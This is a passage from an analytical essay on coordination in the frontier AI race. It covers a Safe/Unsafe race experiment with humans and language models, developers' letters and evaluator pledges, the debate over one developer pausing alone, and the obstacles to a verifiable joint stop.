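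The company that had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

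Suppose first that each player had to make the same choice in every round, and that the race lasted nine rounds, its expected length. The average payoffs would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone (T) | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

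The players could change their choice every round, though, which made it very attractive to cheat a little. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win the whole 100-point prize by choosing Unsafe just once. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that one round added only a 10% risk of a setback and raised the player's average payoff from 59 to 99. For the same reason, a player who was half a step behind would get none of the prize without catching up.

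From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. One caption in the paper reverses the difference, but the summary table and the discussion both show more Unsafe play at 10%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that there would be less Unsafe play at 90% than at 60% and that players' attitudes to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction.

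The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other groups in more than risk. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

Players mostly reacted to each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned any of these analyses in advance, so the findings need to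 be confirmed in a new experiment.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game. The table shows how often each population for which they report exact figures chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
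| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A model can have an average close to the human one and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into 11 common patterns. Humans used all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Giving it the arithmetic for each round raised its rate of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. When the game used the letters P and Q instead of "Safe" and "Unsafe", its behaviour depended on which letter stood for which choice. A model's rate of Unsafe choices in this game is therefore weak evidence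 of how it would advise or run a company.

The human results are more useful, but only for a narrow purpose. They suggest that people match a rival's risky behaviour even when the risk to themselves is high, as a stag hunter would. They can't show whether rivals would stop together, because nobody in the experiment could stop, and safe development was only a slower way to race. The players also couldn't talk or sign agreements, they saw each other's moves after every round, and a setback hurt only the winner. In a real AI race, companies can hide what they are doing, and a disaster could hurt everyone.

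### What developers and their staff have offered

Real developers can talk, and in late July 2026, 1,224 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi reprints the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, which probably helped it attract so many signatures.

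The letter's signatories think a developer that stopped alone would be worse off. The letter doesn't say whether their employers would stop if everyone else did, so we can't tell from it whether the developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

Amodei's essay went further. The news agency ANI reported in September that it set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By November OpenAI had what Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". These moves resemble Osgood's programme of small, announced concessions. Admitting evaluators gives up much less than stopping would, so it is only weak evidence of whether either company would stop. It is useful mainly because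 a later agreement would need such evaluators anyway.

OpenAI also has a conditional policy that works in the opposite direction. According to 80,000 Hours, the company changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company in a stag hunt could sensibly adopt such a rule to avoid being the only careful one. But if every developer adopted it, the least careful developer could set the standard for all, as the lowest choice did in the experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues.

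| Statement | Whom does it bind? | Condition | Who would check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter | Nobody | None, because it only asks for tools | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's call for coordination | Nobody | Other developers and governments take part | Evaluators inside the companies |
| Promises to admit evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their public word | OpenAI's matches Anthropic's | The evaluators, as far as the companies let them |
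| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI, which can change it | Lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor does without them | OpenAI |

None of these is a conditional commitment to stop. Such a commitment would have to list the developers that must sign and what each must stop doing. A developer would risk almost nothing by signing one, so a refusal would suggest that it prefers racing to a joint stop or doubts that anyone could enforce the pledge.

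One developer has at least shown that it can pause. In the summer, OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was very good at hacking, and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. 80,000 Hours calls the decision expensive and admirable, but adds that the testers could not tell whether Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. The pause did not depend on what other companies did, and it gave them no particular reason to pause too.

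### Should one developer stop first?

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander's essay "Against SURA" started a dispute over whether a developer that fears its own technology should stop without waiting for the others. In the essay, SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is the view that worried companies should stop, worried employees should resign, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI development, regardless of whether anyone else follows.

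Scott Alexander supports a joint stop. According to Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander calls the attempt to get one Plan A and everything else Plan C. In Plan C, the more careful developers stay ahead, use their lead to work on safety, and release their most powerful AI only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. His best argument is that Plan A will probably fail, and that the world is then safer if careful people are still in the lead. Developers and employees who have already left can't help with Plan C.

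Whether he is right depends on how much difference the careful developer makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that things turn out well 95% of the time after a joint stop, and that a joint stop has a 10% chance of happening if the careful developer keeps racing. Stopping for good would raise that chance, but if the others raced on, they would do so without the careful developer. The table shows how high the chance of a joint stop must become for leaving to be worthwhile.

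| Chance of a good outcome if the race continues with the careful developer | If it continues without it | Chance of a joint stop needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 61% |
| 80% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 45% | 19% |

In the first row, stopping alone is worthwhile only if it makes a joint stop at least six times as likely, which would be a large effect for one company to have. In the last row, it only has to make a joint stop about twice as likely. People who think the race will probably end badly whoever leads it therefore have much more reason to favour stopping alone.

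The disputants disagree about these numbers. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Zvi is less certain than either, but thinks companies might fail to carry out even a sound alignment plan, and that people might misuse AI even if it did what they intended.

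Zvi says Alexander's strongest point is about what happens if Plan A fails. He replies that Alexander judges the strategy as if all the careful people left at once. Zvi thinks one more resignation or call to stop may well help Plan A without harming Plan C much, or may even help both. He also rejects the argument that it is fine to build something dangerous because someone else would otherwise build it.

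Jacob Coxon had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he resigned from Anthropic before his stock options vested and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views. Giving up the money made his warning more credible. But the attention may not last, and a hundredth resignation would probably get much less than the first.

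Irving (2026) raises a different objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, which is that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, and later works with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition. It moves its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not follow, it resumes training.

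A temporary pause is much less risky for the company than stopping for good. In the first row of the table, a careful developer that stopped for good lowered the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60% if nobody followed. If a developer whose temporary pause fails loses only part of its lead, and the chance of a good outcome falls only to 78%, then the chance of a joint stop has to rise to 21%, instead of 61%, for the pause to be worthwhile.

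Alexander's side can reply that a conditional pledge would be safer still, since the company would never have to pause alone. Irving answers that such a pledge is not necessarily easier to get, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. This would matter much less with a clear text, binding signatures and someone to check them, because the company could count the signatures. Until those exist, a company that pledges to pause if everyone else does can still decide that the others haven't quite paused.

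Irving's own plan has a similar weakness at the end of the pause. The company has to judge whether its rivals have responded before deciding whether to resume, and it will be under pressure to decide that they haven't. A fixed date would make that decision harder to fudge. But a rival that knows the date can keep training until then and gain several months on the company that paused.

The timing of a pause also affects what others can learn from it. A company that has just released a new model may lose little by pausing for two months, much as the Soviet Union lost little by announcing a halt to nuclear tests just after a large series. A pause in the middle of a large training run would set the company back more, so it would be better evidence that the company wants a joint stop.

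In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He argues that it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist plan to win the race. In both, people who think of themselves as the good side build dangerous AI quickly so that the bad side does not get there first. The motives may be very different, but rivals see only the speed, so a developer that races in order to be careful later gives them the same reason to race as one that wants to dominate them. This is a version of the security dilemma, and it means that Plan C makes Plan A less likely.

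Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he had said many times he would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. Alexander's second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment, and he accepts that they might fail to arrange one. The writers therefore disagree less about the goal than the titles of their essays suggest. The main question left is whether a developer makes a joint stop more or less likely by continuing to race while asking for one, and none of them has much evidence about that.

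### What a joint exit would still need

To stop together, developers would have to agree on what "stop" means. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. An agreement could limit releases, large training runs, computing power or research, but none of these limits covers everything. A limit on releases would let companies keep building stronger models for their own use. A limit on large training runs would let them improve their methods through small experiments and then advance faster once they resumed. In Gan's model, this can leave the others too little time to respond.

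Letting each company define its own pause, as Irving suggests, makes a first step easier but a joint exit harder. Suppose one company stops its large training runs but continues small experiments, and another does the reverse. Each can say it has paused and the other hasn't. If they had signed conditional pledges, they could disagree about whether either was bound.

Someone also has to check that the developers have stopped. The ChinaTalk discussion covers how much access evaluators should get, including to a company's internal messages, and how much everyone relies on METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. An evaluator inside a company can discover an unannounced training run long before the public would, which shortens the detection lag. But if evaluators are there only at the company's invitation, the company can ask them to leave, and may do so just when there is something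 to find. One conclusion of the discussion is that no such arrangement will survive without legislation.

Antitrust law gives American companies another reason for caution. It restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and a promise by the leading developers not to build better products could look like one. A court might refuse to enforce the pledge, and the companies might face penalties for signing it. The concern is reasonable, because rivals that agree to stop developing better AI could also use safety as a pretext for keeping prices high. A company that pauses on its own, as in Irving's plan, probably takes less legal risk than one that signs a contract with its rivals. The companies would want the government to approve any binding agreement or to impose the limits itself, as Congress did with cigarette commercials.

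In the autumn of 2026, the developers could not count on government support. ChinaTalk reports that President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy in the same week that Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Zvi wrote in *The Curve Bends You* in late October that the companies were trying to pace frontier development while the government got in the way, though he hoped this might soon change.

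Even an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Hanania is puzzled that China has not tried to slow AI research, since its government readily suppresses other things it considers harmful. Its leaders may think the danger is small, in which case they would have to change their minds about the risk. They may want to catch up first, which puts them in the position of the laggard who wants compensation for a freeze. Or they may be waiting to see what the United States does, and only in that case would a credible American offer be enough.

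Checking an agreement between the two countries would be harder than checking one between two companies in California. An evaluator who can confirm that a company isn't training a new model may also learn how it trained the last one, which neither government would want the other to know. This is Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that reveal too much. Measuring only a data centre's use of computing power would reveal less, but it could miss research that needs little computing power.

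The companies that lead today could also agree among themselves and leave everyone else out, which is Alexander's second choice. Such a pause would be safe only for about as long as their lead over the outsiders. If the closest outsider were nine months behind and kept its pace, the leaders could pause for at most nine months, minus the time they needed to start again. They might have longer if the outsider had been learning from their published work and products, because it would slow down once the leaders stopped releasing anything new. ChinaTalk names the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot among those still pressing ahead, so a pause that lasted for years would eventually have to include them.
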